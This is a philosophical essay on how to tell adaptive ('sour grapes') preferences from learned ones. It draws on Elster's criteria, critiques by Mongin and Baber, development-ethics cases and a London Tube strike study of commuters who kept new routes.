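# Restoring a lost option to tell adapted preferences from learned ones

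## Sour grapes, learning and the idea of restoring the option

An adaptive preference is shaped by which options are available rather than by how good they are. The usual illustration is Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes, which the French poet Jean de La Fontaine retold in the seventeenth century. In his version, a nearly starving fox sees what look like ripe grapes at the top of a trellis. He would gladly eat them but cannot reach them, so he declares them too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine then asks whether this was not better than complaining.

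The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable to pose a problem for moral philosophy in the essay *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982) and the book *Sour Grapes* (1983). He challenges the utilitarian view that a society should judge its arrangements by how far they satisfy people's wants. In the book's title chapter he asks why satisfying wants should be the standard when people tend to adjust their wants to what is possible. If someone keeps the fox away from the grapes, a utilitarian can record no loss, since the fox thinks them sour anyway. But the fox thinks them sour only because he is convinced that he will not get them, so his low opinion of them is a poor defence of the arrangement that produced it.

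Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition, identifies two objections to the utilitarian. The first is that if people's desires could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them, so the instruction to satisfy desires would give no reason to choose one policy over another. The second is an intuition that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however good he is at making the best of things. The first objection holds in full only if desires can adapt without limit, and real people's desires do not seem to. The philosopher Hugh Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, observes that people who face widespread powerlessness tend to sink into unhappy resignation instead of losing the desires they cannot fulfil. The case against the utilitarian therefore depends mostly on the intuition about the fox, and whether that intuition is right depends on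 what exactly happened to his preferences.

The fable is an unclear example of preference change because the fox makes a factual mistake about the grapes, which are not sour. Holton notes that the fox could simply have stopped wanting them, without making any mistake. Breakey calls this "Hellenistic adaptation", after the Stoics and Epicureans, who advised people to drop desires they had little chance of fulfilling. He also describes another process, which he thinks fits Elster's examples best. The person works up a distaste for the unattainable thing and rehearses its defects whenever it comes to mind, but still wants it underneath. If the lover, the promotion or the grapes become available, she easily drops the distaste and admits that she wanted them all along. If Breakey is right about such cases, restoring the option reveals an existing preference rather than creating a new one.

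### Adapting, learning, habit and planning

The feasible set is the set of options that a person can actually choose from at a given time. A tenant's might be the flats that are vacant this month and within her budget. Beliefs about the feasible set matter as much as the set itself, since a tenant who wrongly thinks that a flat has gone will treat it as gone. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ben Colburn (2011) accordingly explains adaptive preferences by what people believe they cannot have. For example, a job applicant might be rejected by a firm and within a week describe the work there as dull, although he has found out nothing new about it.

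A learned preference is one that has changed because of experience or information about what the options are like. A shopper who switches cereals after reading the sugar content on the box has a learned preference. Often people can learn what an option is like only by experiencing it. The economics paper *Preference Discovery* starts from the possibility that people do not know their own tastes until they have tried things, and takes its epigraph from *Green Eggs and Ham*, the Dr. Seuss story whose hero refuses a dish before tasting it. Psychologists use "learned" differently when they speak of learned helplessness, the passivity that sets in when nothing a person does improves her situation. Breakey remarks that "learned" there means only "conditioned". A person whom failure has conditioned into passivity may not have found out anything about the options she gave up.

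A habit is a preference that persists because of repetition, whether or not the person learned anything. An example is someone who has bought the same newspaper for twenty years and keeps buying it after a new owner has replaced most of the writers.

Character planning means deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. Colburn gives the example of a person who is always powerfully hungry and so cultivates a taste for cheap food, in order to eat as much as possible. This seems to closely resemble the fox's adjustment, since in both cases a belief about what is possible changes a want, yet Elster objects only to the fox's. He holds that a blind drive changes the fox's preference without his awareness. Colburn finds this too loose, because most innocent preferences, such as wanting to sleep at night, also arise without conscious effort. He proposes instead that the explanation of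 an adaptive preference has to stay hidden from the person who holds it. The fox cannot go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that their height is his only reason for believing it, whereas the hungry person can state exactly why she acquired her taste and still keep it. Luc Bovens argues instead, in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes does not.

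Many actual changes of heart probably fall between the two sides of Colburn's distinction. Breakey mentions people who burn old photographs or tell themselves to grow up. They are shaping their wants on purpose, but without anything like a Stoic's discipline.

Character planning is also easy to confuse with precommitment, in which a person restricts her own future options. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The ropes limit what he can do but don't weaken his longing. If he had instead trained himself to find the song tedious, that would have been character planning, because he would have changed his desire and left his options alone. Elster discussed precommitment in the earlier *Ulysses and the Sirens*, which is about people who choose their own constraints, and character planning in *Sour Grapes*, which is about constraints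 that shape what people prefer.

### Choice, preference and satisfaction

When an option closes, a person may choose differently, prefer differently, or feel more or less satisfied, and any of these can happen without the others. The fox cannot reach the grapes, so his walking away is no evidence of whether he would rather have them. Breakey describes people who come to think a desire immoral and refuse to act on it but still have it, so their choices change while their preferences do not. He also sets aside, as a separate matter, adaptations that change a person's satisfaction but not her preferences.

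"Satisfaction" has two senses. In the philosophical sense, which *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* spells out, a person's preference that something be the case is satisfied if and only if it is the case, even if she doesn't know about it or feel anything. Here the word means the feeling of being satisfied, which psychologists measure by asking people to rate it.

Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent took such ratings in six experiments with 1,304 people, according to *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Pedersen, 2020), a notice from the Norwegian School of Economics. The researchers explain the procedure in Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* Participants took a practice trial of a cognitive test and received invented feedback that placed half of them in the bottom 20 per cent and half in the top 20 per cent. All of them then predicted,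 on scales from zero to ten, how much happiness, gratitude and pride they would feel if they finished in the top 10 per cent on the real test. Those told they had done badly predicted less of each, and also called the test irrelevant to who they were and to their future success. But when they did receive a top result, they were just as happy as those told they had done well, and much happier than they had predicted.

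This follows the fable of the fox, except that participants got the grapes in the end, and their low valuation disappeared as soon as they succeeded. They had underestimated how strongly they would react, whereas earlier research had mostly found that people overestimate their reactions to future events. The ratings measure predicted and felt satisfaction, so preference has to be inferred. A participant might expect a top score to bring her little joy and still prefer it to a poor one. The invented feedback changed what people believed they could achieve, not their ability, and it did so within a single session with little at stake.

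### The option-restoration test

The examples of the fox and the disappointed test-takers suggest a way to tell adaptation from learning, called the option-restoration test. A preference is adaptive if it would disappear once the missing option became available, and learned if it would remain.

Suppose that the vine sags overnight and the grapes hang at the height of the fox's nose. If he eats them eagerly, his preference for going without has vanished, and it counts as adaptive. Suppose instead that a woman has always eaten grapes until a blight kills every vine in her district. She tries berries because nothing else is available and finds that she likes them better. Years later the vines recover and grapes return to the market at the old price. She tastes a few and goes on buying berries. Her preference for berries has survived, so it counts as learned, although she would never have formed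 it without the blight.

Both preferences began with a loss of options, so asking where a preference came from is not enough to tell them apart. While the grapes are missing, the fox and the woman also behave alike, since neither eats grapes and both say they do not want any. The difference shows only when the grapes return, or in a well-founded guess about what would happen if they did. Because the test concerns what would happen, a preference can be adaptive even if nobody ever lowers the vine. Elster's own criteria for adaptive preferences are more exact than this plain version, and later writers have proposed rival criteria.

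### Acting on other people's preferences

A district council deciding how to spend some money asks residents whether they want grapes. The fox and the berry-eater both say no. If the council accepts both answers, the fox stays hungry when a ladder would have let him reach the grapes. If it dismisses both as sour grapes, it spends the money on fruit the berry-eater doesn't want and implies that she doesn't know her own mind. Doctors, trustees and aid agencies face the same difficulty. So would a value learner, an artificial system that infers what people value from their choices, statements or reactions and acts on the inference.

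The problem is well known in development ethics. The economist Amartya Sen warned that a person who is underfed, ill and without shelter can still score high on happiness if he has come to "take pleasure in small mercies", a line the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns quotes in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Sen founded the capability approach, which assesses how well people are doing by what they are really able to do and be. Its followers normally respect a person's decision to leave an opportunity unused. Robeyns points out that this respect is misplaced if the person ignores the opportunity only because she long ago stopped thinking of it as meant for her.

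Observers can just as easily make the opposite error and see adaptation where there is none. Robeyns cites the philosopher Serene Khader's warning that outsiders may blame people's psychology for what is really a constraint, miss a sensible trade-off between two goods, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. The evidence on how common adaptation is does not rule out any of these mistakes. Tania Burchardt analysed a cohort of British people born in 1970 and found that, among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. She thinks adaptation may be part of the explanation, but a teenager may leave because she has lowered her hopes or because her family needs a wage. David Clark, reviewing work in development studies, concluded that the evidence gives the adaptation argument only limited support.

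### Natural experiments

Observing people who have regained a lost option would help to tell adapted preferences from learned ones, but people often restore the option themselves. Someone who moves back to her home town after ten years away probably wanted to live there already, so her contentment is weak evidence about those who stayed away. A natural experiment avoids this problem because an outside event changes some people's options for reasons unrelated to their preferences.

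A strike on the London Underground provides a small and well-documented example of a lost option being restored. A union called its members out for 48 hours from the evening of February 4, 2014, over plans to close ticket offices and cut jobs, a dispute unrelated to commuters' preferences between routes. Of the network's 270 stations, 171 closed for at least part of the strike, and all were open again by the morning of February 7. For *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) obtained journey records for the four weeks around the strike from Transport for London and used travel card numbers to follow individual commuters. They limited their sample to people who had travelled in the morning rush hour on all 18 working days without a strike. *The upside of London Tube strikes* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) reports that around one in 20 commuters stayed with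 a new route after the strike.

Those commuters resemble the woman with the berries. They lost their usual route, tried another, and did not go back when the usual route was restored. The economists have two reasons for thinking that the commuters had learned something. First, the psychological research they cite suggests that two days is too short for a new habit to form. Second, *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017), the published version of the study, reports a stronger effect among people who live where the Underground map is more distorted, and where travellers who rely on it therefore have most to learn. The map can mislead badly. For example, Covent Garden and Leicester Square are 260 metres apart, yet passengers still pay for the 20-second ride between them.

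The travel records contain only commuters' choices, so they do not show whether those who switched enjoyed their journeys more. They end on February 15 and cover only six working days after the stations reopened. Most commuters went back to their old route, and the records do not show whether they had tried an alternative and found it worse or returned out of habit.

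## Elster's two criteria: reversibility and no reversed ranking

Some London commuters kept their new route after the strike ended and their old station reopened. Elster uses the same kind of sign to tell learning from adaptation, since he expects a learned change to last after a return to the original situation. His second criterion, which doesn't require such a return, is that losing an option should not reverse a person's ranking of any two options. Some people, including the woman with the berries, pass one criterion and fail the other.

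Reversibility and reversal are easy to confuse. A preference is reversible if it changes back when the circumstances do. A reversal is a change from strictly preferring one option to strictly preferring the other, and it may be permanent.

### Elster's map of preference change

Elster first published his classification in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) and reworked it a year later in *Sour Grapes*. One of its divisions is between adaptive change, which brings wants closer to what is possible, and counteradaptive change, which moves them further away, as when someone in Paris would rather live in London and, once in London, would rather live in Paris. Elster thinks counteradaptive preferences cause less trouble for ethics, because a person who loses her craving for whatever she lacks becomes both more autonomous and better satisfied. A person who stops adapting may become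 more autonomous but less happy.

Elster also distinguishes changes by how they come about. An intended change, such as character planning, starts from a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire. A caused change comes from a blind drive like the one Elster sees in the fox. He cites counteradaptive preferences, which nobody would choose to have, as evidence that such drives exist.

Elster thinks adaptation and character planning may also leave different traces. Adaptation tends to overshoot, making people meeker than their circumstances require. It also tends to lower people's opinion of what is out of reach, while character planning raises their opinion of what is within reach. A man in a less than perfect marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him, or he can cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin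 (1991) objects in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* that ordinary utility theory cannot express this contrast because it has no absolute zero. If grapes start two points above berries, lowering grapes by three and raising berries by three both leave berries one point ahead. Elster accepts that in most cases an observer has to look at how the want came about.

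### The labourer who has lived in both places

The remaining division, between reversible and irreversible change, comes from an argument about wages. Farm workers sometimes stay on the land even though they earn less than factory workers. The standard economic explanation is that they like being their own masters, or that the things they buy are cheaper there, so moving them to the city would make them worse off. Sen had replied that tastes depend on past experience, and that a person who is reluctant to move may eventually stop disliking the city.

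Elster takes this to mean that the move is justified if the labourer, once in the city, prefers city life. He considers two reasons for that preference. The labourer may have learned what cities are like, in which case sending him back to the farm would not by itself restore his old preference. Or he may have become used and resigned to the city, in which case a spell in the countryside would restore it.

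Elster does not treat irreversibility as proof of learning. Addiction can also be irreversible, and a person who has learned one thing may change her mind again by learning more. He claims only that irreversibility best distinguishes the two explanations in a case like the labourer's.

Habit is hard to classify in this scheme. The 1982 essay groups "habituation and resignation" together as reversible. In the 1983 book, according to Mongin, habit and learning are both irreversible and look alike from the outside. Mongin asks whether a farmer who once worked in the city and goes back nostalgically to the countryside is an addict or an informed man. Elster uses the idea of a divided self to answer such questions. Mongin finds this idea relevant but sketchy, and hard to reconcile with a theory that requires only consistent preferences. The economists who studied the Tube strike also had to distinguish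 habit from learning, which is why it mattered to their argument that the strike was short.

The labourer's case matters for policy because learned preferences can guide a planner. If people who have tried both lives prefer the city, their opinion deserves more weight than that of people who know only one. Elster considers letting everyone try out alternatives without commitment, but he doubts that this would be good for them, since people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would choose with more information but have "less substance as persons". If the labourer instead prefers whichever place he lives in, his preferences give no reason to move him or to leave him alone. A utilitarian might still compare a contented city life with a contented country one, but would need to measure amounts of satisfaction rather than rely on people's rankings alone.

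### The condition against reversed rankings

Elster states his other criterion formally but offers it "quite tentatively". Let S₁ and S₂ be two feasible sets, and let R₁ and R₂ be a person's rankings under each. Both rankings cover every option, including the ones she cannot have. x P₁ y means that she strictly prefers x to y under R₁, and x I₁ y means that she is indifferent between them. Her preferences meet the condition if there are no options x and y such that x P₁ y and y P₂ x. Mongin finds the same ban on strict reversals, also stated tentatively, on page 131 of the 1983 book.

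The condition allows a good deal of adjustment. Suppose the fox prefers grapes to berries and can no longer reach the grapes. He can come to like berries just as much by deliberately raising his opinion of them. He can stop caring about the difference between red and green grapes, which no longer affects anything he does. If he used to be indifferent between two kinds of berry, he can develop a preference, because he now has to choose between them. But the condition rules out coming to prefer berries to grapes, which would be more adjustment than his situation calls for. It also rules out switching from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries, since losing the grapes gives him no reason to reorder the fruit he can still pick.

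Elster wants the condition against reversed rankings because sour grapes and character planning can both lead a person to like best something she can actually have. A reversal is a sign that adaptation caused the change, since someone planning her own character would have had no reason to reverse her ranking.

Elster's main illustration is a conjectural case about a concentration camp. A free civilian ranks being a civilian first, a prisoner second and a guard last. Inside the camp, where he can only be a prisoner or a guard, he comes to rank being a guard first, a free civilian second and a prisoner last. In both situations his first choice is available to him, which proves nothing either way. But he has strictly reversed his rankings of guard against civilian and guard against prisoner. If captivity had instead made him indifferent between being a civilian and a prisoner, but he still ranked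 both above being a guard, Elster would have seen "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

The two reversals in this example are not equally suspicious. It is hard to think of anything the man could have learned in the camp that would make a guard's life better than freedom. But he had never been a prisoner when he first ranked being a prisoner above being a guard, and he may have reversed that ranking because he found out what being a prisoner was like. His new ranking would then be learned, though hardly admirable. The formal condition treats both reversals the same way.

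### Three dates

The same difficulty arises for the woman with the berries. Suppose she would have ranked grapes first if asked before the blight, and that the fox's change of heart is real, not the pretended distaste Breakey describes. Their rankings are then as follows.

| Date | Fox | Berry-eater |
|---|---|---|
| Grapes available | Grapes above going without | Grapes above berries |
| Grapes gone | Going without above grapes | Berries above grapes |
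| Grapes back | Grapes above going without | Berries above grapes |

The fox and the berry-eater both reverse a strict preference between the first date and the second, so both fail Elster's condition. An observer who had only these two dates would have to call the berry-eater's preference adaptive, although she just found a fruit she likes better. The condition is convenient because it doesn't require restoring the lost option, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish her from the fox.

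The third date tells the fox and the berry-eater apart. When the grapes come back, he reverses his preference again and she does not. The option-restoration test in effect checks for reversals between the second and third dates. Comparing the first date with the third would give the wrong answer, because the fox's preference would look steady and the berry-eater would seem to have changed her mind for no reason.

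The third date also casts doubt on the formal condition's premise that each feasible set goes with one ranking. The fox fits this premise because he wants the grapes whenever he can reach them. The berry-eater has the same options at the first and third dates but ranks them differently, so something other than her options must have changed her ranking. This is what Elster means by calling learning irreversible.

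Some people pass Elster's condition and still count as adapted under the option-restoration test. Suppose a fox disciplines himself until he does not care whether he gets the grapes, then wants them again when the vine sags within reach. He passes Elster's condition because he moves from preference to indifference and back, never reversing a strict preference, but the test counts him as adapted because his indifference ends when the grapes return. Elster would be inclined to see him as a successful Stoic. Later critics such as Colburn have proposed criteria that deal with deliberate adjustment more directly.

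Even a clear result at the third date leaves open whether the new preference is also adaptive. Elster says that when the feasible set changes, a person with adaptive preferences may either readapt to the new set or stop adapting altogether. A fox who likes whatever he can reach will want the grapes when the vine sags and scorn them again if it springs back. His renewed appetite shows that his scorn was adaptive, but the appetite may be adaptive too. For Elster, the best evidence that a person has stopped adapting is that she now wants something she still cannot have, as the fox would if he finished the grapes and began to long for peaches behind a wall.

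### Situations and feasible sets

Mongin shows that a person's situation differs from her feasible set, though Elster often treats them as the same thing. The traveller who longs for London when she is in Paris and for Paris when she is in London can always leave for the other city, so her feasible set never changes. Her preference depends on where she is, whereas the fox's, on the most plausible reading, depends on what he can reach. According to Mongin, the true opposite of the fox is therefore the person who thinks the grass is greener on the other side of the fence.

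Mongin would separate the two kinds of dependence from the start. He borrows a scheme from decision theory that distinguishes the state of the world, the actions open to a person and the consequences of those actions. Preferences rank consequences, and they may vary with the state, with the available actions or with both. Elster discusses the distinction late in his argument and regards it as merely conceptual. He says that city and countryside are shorthand for many ways of living, and that someone who prefers the city overall may still prefer some kinds of farming to some city jobs.

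Giving the labourer a train ticket home changes his feasible set, whereas sending him to live on the farm for a year changes his situation. He might refuse the ticket and yet, after a year on the farm, not want to leave it. Under the plain option-restoration test, his refusal would make his preference for the city a learned one, but by Elster's standard of moving him back it would be adaptive. The berry-eater tasted a few grapes when they returned but went on living on berries, so her case shows only what she prefers while berries are her usual food.

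### Ranking what one has never had

Mongin also objects to the demand that a person rank everything, including things outside her experience. Economists make a mild version of this demand when they suppose shoppers have preferences between baskets of goods they cannot afford. Mongin finds this reasonable but doubts how far it extends. In the camp example, the demand requires the free civilian to have settled views about life as a prisoner and as a guard before he has seen a camp.

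The difficulty is greater in Elster's discussion of the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He compares three societies: the pre-industrial one, the industrial one that replaced it and a possible industrial one in which more people share the benefits. Before industrialisation, people preferred the pre-industrial society to the other two. Afterwards, they ranked the possible industrial society first, the actual one second and the pre-industrial one last. Mongin remarks that this account gives people in the pre-industrial society a "premonition of the society to come".

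His objection partly helps the berry-eater. If she had no view about berries before the blight, she had no ranking to reverse, so she passes Elster's condition. She fails it only if a guess about a fruit she had never eaten counts as a strict preference. *Preference Discovery* allows that people may not know their tastes until they have tried things, which would be a reason to say that such a guess does not count.

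Elster uses the Industrial Revolution to argue that a gain in autonomy can outweigh a loss of satisfaction. He imagines that wants grew faster than the means of meeting them, so that people were less satisfied than before but would not have wanted to go back. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction would have to prefer the old society. Elster rejects that conclusion because he thinks people had stopped fitting their wants to narrow circumstances. His evidence is that they now wanted a more generous industrial society, which they did not have.

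Mongin notices that the same people had also reversed a strict preference, since they once ranked the old society above the actual industrial one and now ranked it below. So the change counts as a gain in autonomy by one of Elster's criteria and violates the other. Elster has a partial answer in his 1982 essay, where he treats wanting the unattainable as proof of release and looks for the absence of reversals only in people who can have their favourite option. He also expects to use this second test rarely, because few people consciously plan their characters. But he introduces the ban on reversals as a condition that autonomous preferences should meet for every pair of options, and on that wording the conflict remains.

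### A changed belief or a changed preference

La Fontaine's fox may not be an example of adaptive preferences, because he is mistaken about the grapes. Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from wishful thinking, in which people misperceive a situation instead of changing how they value it. In his example, someone who misses a promotion may say that her superiors are afraid of her ability, which is a belief, or that the top job is not worth having, which is a preference.

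An observer cannot tell from a single refusal whether the fox's belief or his taste has changed. Suppose that the fox values ripe grapes at 10, sour grapes at −2 and walking on at 0, and thinks it 90 per cent likely that the grapes are ripe. Eating them is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8, so he wants them. If he persuades himself that the chance of ripeness is only 10 per cent, the value falls to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and he walks on. He also walks on if he still thinks ripeness 90 per cent likely but has come to value ripe grapes at −1, since eating them is then worth −1.1. When only his belief has changed, he still prefers ripe grapes to none, so he has reversed his ranking of two actions, eating and walking on, but not of those two outcomes. The observer could distinguish the cases by offering grapes that the fox knows are ripe, which he would refuse only if his taste had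 changed.

In *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*, Brian Hill (2007) treats sour grapes as a problem about how a person's decisions in different situations are related. Hill argues that existing theories of preference change do not adequately capture the phenomenon, compares three models of it, and discusses the difficulties that arise when several decisions and situations are involved. Hill lists preference change, belief change, and the elicitation of beliefs and utilities (working them out from a person's choices) among the paper's subjects. On this approach, a good model has to account for the fox's other choices as well as his refusal of the grapes.

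The paper *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* draws a related distinction. In its first model, a person's preferences change only because she receives new information, while her fundamental beliefs and desires stay fixed. In its second, her prior beliefs may also change, but her fundamental desires may not. The berry-eater fits the first model, since she tasted the berries. The fox who talks himself into thinking the grapes sour has received no information about them, so explaining his change requires at least the second model.

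A similar disagreement about beliefs and wants has arisen in research on real people. *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study of the United States armed forces, found more frustration about promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were better. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to soldiers' beliefs, arguing that frequent promotions gave them excessive hopes. Elster suggests that where promotion was common enough, and awarded on general enough grounds, soldiers may have stopped suppressing their wish for it. If he is right, the frustration came from opening an option to people who had given up wanting it, but the finding also fits Merton's explanation.

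### Another meaning of "adaptive"

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, uses "adaptive preferences" for a general tendency to value one's present position more highly than one would from somewhere else. He also calls this preference conservatism. It differs from both of Elster's criteria, and from the use of the phrase in *Sour Grapes*, where it describes a defect.

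He writes ρ(x) for the preferences a person settles into if she goes on consuming x. Her preferences are adaptive if, whenever she prefers y to x under ρ(x), she also prefers y to x under ρ(y). The same must hold when "prefers" is replaced by "likes at least as much". For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris must still prefer Paris once she has moved there and grown used to it. Fixed preferences also meet this definition, and he treats them as a special case, as zero is a special case of speed.

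Von Weizsäcker's definition of adaptive preferences excludes the traveller who always wants to be in the other city, whom Elster calls counteradaptive. But it allows the reversals that Elster forbids, so someone who prefers Berlin while living in Berlin and Paris while living in Paris can still have adaptive preferences.

Elster needs the definition to judge whether people are better off when their preferences change along the way. He considers sequences of small changes, each of which the person regards as an improvement by the preferences she has at the time. He borrows an example from von Weizsäcker to show how such a sequence can go wrong. A person craves variety so much that she accepts any increase in whichever of two goods she has less of. She goes from ½ unit of one and 1½ of the other to ¾ and ½, then to ¼ and ¾, then to ⅜ and ¼. She welcomes each step, but her total falls from 2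 units to ⅝.

A person with adaptive preferences can still make a series of choices that returns her to where she started. Von Weizsäcker describes such a person, who ranks B above A above C when used to A, C above B above A when used to B, and A above C above B when used to C. She will willingly move from A to B to C and back to A. He proves that such circles are impossible if preferences are also continuous, if people always prefer more of every good, and if a regularity condition limits how the indifference curves of different preferences can cross. One basket can then count as better than another in a limited sense, because a series of improvements leads from the worse to the better and none leads back.

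The option-restoration test counts the berry-eater's loyalty to berries as learned. Von Weizsäcker would expect the same loyalty from someone with adaptive preferences, who has become used to berries and resists a change. His discussion of adaptive preferences also covers information that people gain by consuming things, so in his terms, unlike the test's, a preference can be both learned and adaptive.

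## Other versions of the test and what each says about deference

Philosophers who discuss adaptation often have in mind a question close to the option-restoration test but not identical to it, and the same person can pass one version and fail another. Depending on the version, a person fails if her preference would vanish when the option opened, if it would vanish once she had tried the option, if it would never have formed had the option been open from the start, or if she would disown it on learning where it came from.

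The choice of version matters because people use the result to decide how far to defer.

### Opening, trying, forming and disowning

The opening version is the option-restoration test, which requires only that the person can now have the thing and knows it. Suppose the fox has sincerely convinced himself that the grapes are sour. When the vine sags and puts them within reach, he may still walk past, since nobody has shown him that he is wrong. He passes the opening version, but he would fail the trying version once he tasted the grapes.

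The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who extended Sen's capability approach, relies on something like the trying version when she claims that people rarely give up central capabilities once they have them. These are things she thinks a person must be able to do to live a decent life, such as live to a normal age or play. If she is right, a woman's lack of interest in reading before she learns how is poor evidence about the worth of literacy, and her refusal to give it up afterwards is much better evidence.

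That refusal supports Nussbaum's claim less than it seems to. People can have a capability without using it, so someone who can read might keep the ability, which is little burden, without caring much for reading. People also resist losing whatever they are used to (von Weizsäcker's preference conservatism), so they might cling to capabilities of no great value. Nussbaum's claim would be better supported if people gave up other familiar things more readily than central capabilities.

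The forming version tests whether a person would have formed the preference under better conditions. Khader makes it part of her criterion for which preferences development workers should question. These preferences conflict with a person's basic flourishing, and she would probably not have formed them in conditions that allowed her to flourish. The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo also defines adaptive preferences partly by what the person would have come to want with better options. A preference can fail this version even if nothing would change it now.

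The disowning version, which follows from Colburn's account of hidden causes, depends on how the person reacts to an explanation. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, the philosopher Jessica Begon describes a woman who gave up her hope of becoming a scientist. If she discovers that she did so because she lacked the talent and was better suited to her present work, she can accept that and carry on. If she instead discovers that a sexist teacher subtly undermined her, his influence cannot be her reason for preferring other work, because she doesn't believe that women are unsuited to science. She has to find an independent reason or drop the preference.

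The philosopher Donald Bruckner also gives the holder's own view a decisive role, but he asks whether she would endorse the preference on reflection. His test and Colburn's can disagree about the same person. Someone may know that ten rejections ended her wish for promotion, and dislike this about herself, yet still not want the job. Her preference passes Colburn's test because nothing is hidden from her, but it is suspect by Bruckner's because she doesn't endorse it.

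### The fox, the Stoic and the chess player

Three cases show how far the versions differ. The fox scorns the grapes but would jump for them if he could reach them. A Stoic whose city bars her family from public office has trained herself to prefer private life. A man who used to play football takes up chess in a prison that has no pitch, and after his release he plays both games but prefers chess.

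| Preference | Would it vanish when the option opened? | Would it vanish after a trial? | Would it never have formed with the option open? | Would the holder disown it on learning its origin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fox's, for going without grapes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Stoic's, for private life over office | No | Uncertain | Yes | No |
| The chess player's, for chess over football | No | No | Yes | No |

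The fox fails every version, which may be why writers who start from the fable have seldom needed to say which one they mean.

The Stoic is harder to classify. She passes the opening version only because her training worked, and a Stoic who ran for office the day the ban ended would fail it. A term in office might revive her old ambition or confirm her low opinion of the job. Her result in the table also depends on the ban having prompted her training. If she would have followed the Stoics anyway, she passes the forming version as well. She already knows why she changed, so she can't discover a cause that she would disown.

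The chess player fails only the forming version of the test. He would never have taken up chess if there had been a pitch in the yard, but that seems to have no bearing on whether an evening of chess is good for him now. Many preferences are like this. People tend to love the language they grew up speaking, and would have loved a different one if their parents had emigrated.

Taken alone, the forming version counts far too many preferences as adaptive. Khader's criterion does not count the chess player's, because chess does not conflict with basic flourishing. But she needs an account of flourishing, which she keeps deliberately vague and expects outsiders to work out with the people concerned. Terlazzo requires that an account of adaptive preferences pick out those that deserve social suspicion, explain why they deserve it, and leave out those that have nothing to do with oppression. The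 love of chess should be left out, whether or not prisons should have football pitches.

### Baber's reply

Baber (2017) argues in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that someone who takes an option as soon as it opens has not adapted her preferences. She defines preferring one thing to another as being disposed to choose it after due deliberation and with all relevant information. A preference is therefore not a feeling, and people can be wrong about their own. On this account, the fox's preference never changed, because he was disposed all along to jump for the grapes if they came within reach. He got rid of his yearning and deceived himself about what he would choose. Baber says he would most prefer to have the grapes without frustration, then to have neither grapes nor frustration, and then to be frustrated without the grapes. While the grapes are out of reach, deceiving himself gets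 him the second outcome, which is the best he can have.

Baber wants to defend the utilitarian view that people are better off when they get what they prefer. If well-being meant satisfying felt desires, getting rid of a desire would do as much good as fulfilling it. In an example from her own diet, she no longer craves bread and cheese and walks past them in the supermarket out of habit, but she would eat them if they did not make her gain weight. A convincing low-calorie Stilton would make her better off even though she does not crave one.

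She applies the same reasoning to women in India whom Nussbaum wrote about. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her, because she believed that she would be destitute if she left. When she found that her family would take her back, contrary to custom, she left him. She had always preferred a home without beatings to a home with them, and either of these to having no home and no beatings. Only her beliefs about which options were available changed.

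Nussbaum also describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They showed no anger about it until a government programme set out to raise their awareness, after which they demanded water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum thinks the programme challenged entrenched preferences. Baber thinks the women had reasonably inferred from long experience that nothing they did would make a difference, until they learned what was available and decided it was worth agitating for.

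Baber's example of a preference that really changed comes from the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the prime minister and begged him to let her leave with her captors. After the police arrested the men, she met one of them several times and their families became friends. A hostage might ask to leave with her captors only because she thinks a police assault is more dangerous, and that would be a choice among poor options, as Vasanti's was. The friendship is harder to explain this way.

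If Baber is right, the opening version is wrong about both the fox, which fails it but never adapted, and Ehnmark, who passes it although captivity changed what she valued.

Much of this follows from how Baber defines preference. She defines it by what a person would choose with all relevant information, so almost any change that follows new information counts as discovering a preference the person already had. On this definition, the woman who turned to berries after the blight must have preferred them beforehand, when she had never tasted one. Baber accepts such results. In her example, a student who picks Spanish because he has never heard of Sanskrit may still prefer Sanskrit. But if new information only uncovers preferences that were already there, the contrast between adapted and learned preferences disappears.

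The definition also makes it hard to say that opening an option could create a preference, the way opening a fridge door turns on the light. If the fox simply likes whatever he can reach, his jump for the grapes is no evidence of how he valued them the day before. Baber could answer that preferring the grapes just means being disposed to choose them when they are available. That would protect her claim by definition, but it would not explain why the fox valued them differently while they were out of reach, which is what Elster wanted to understand.

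Her reading of the Indian cases is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. She criticises Nussbaum for speculating about one woman's thoughts, yet her own view of what the villagers would have said before the programme is also a guess. She adds that people may not take up a new option at once, because they have good reason to doubt it. Very little that the women could do would then count as evidence of adaptation, since taking the option would mean they had preferred it all along and not taking it may just reflect scepticism.

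Baber extends the argument to stated values. In Nigeria, the share of women who said a husband may beat his wife fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013, and in Benin it fell from 39 to 10 per cent over a similar period. She suggests that many women had been reporting what local custom allowed, and that education and wealth show women that people elsewhere live by other rules. Secondary education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting the practice. But the percentages do not show which women changed their minds or why, and they fit a real change in values about as well as Baber's explanation.

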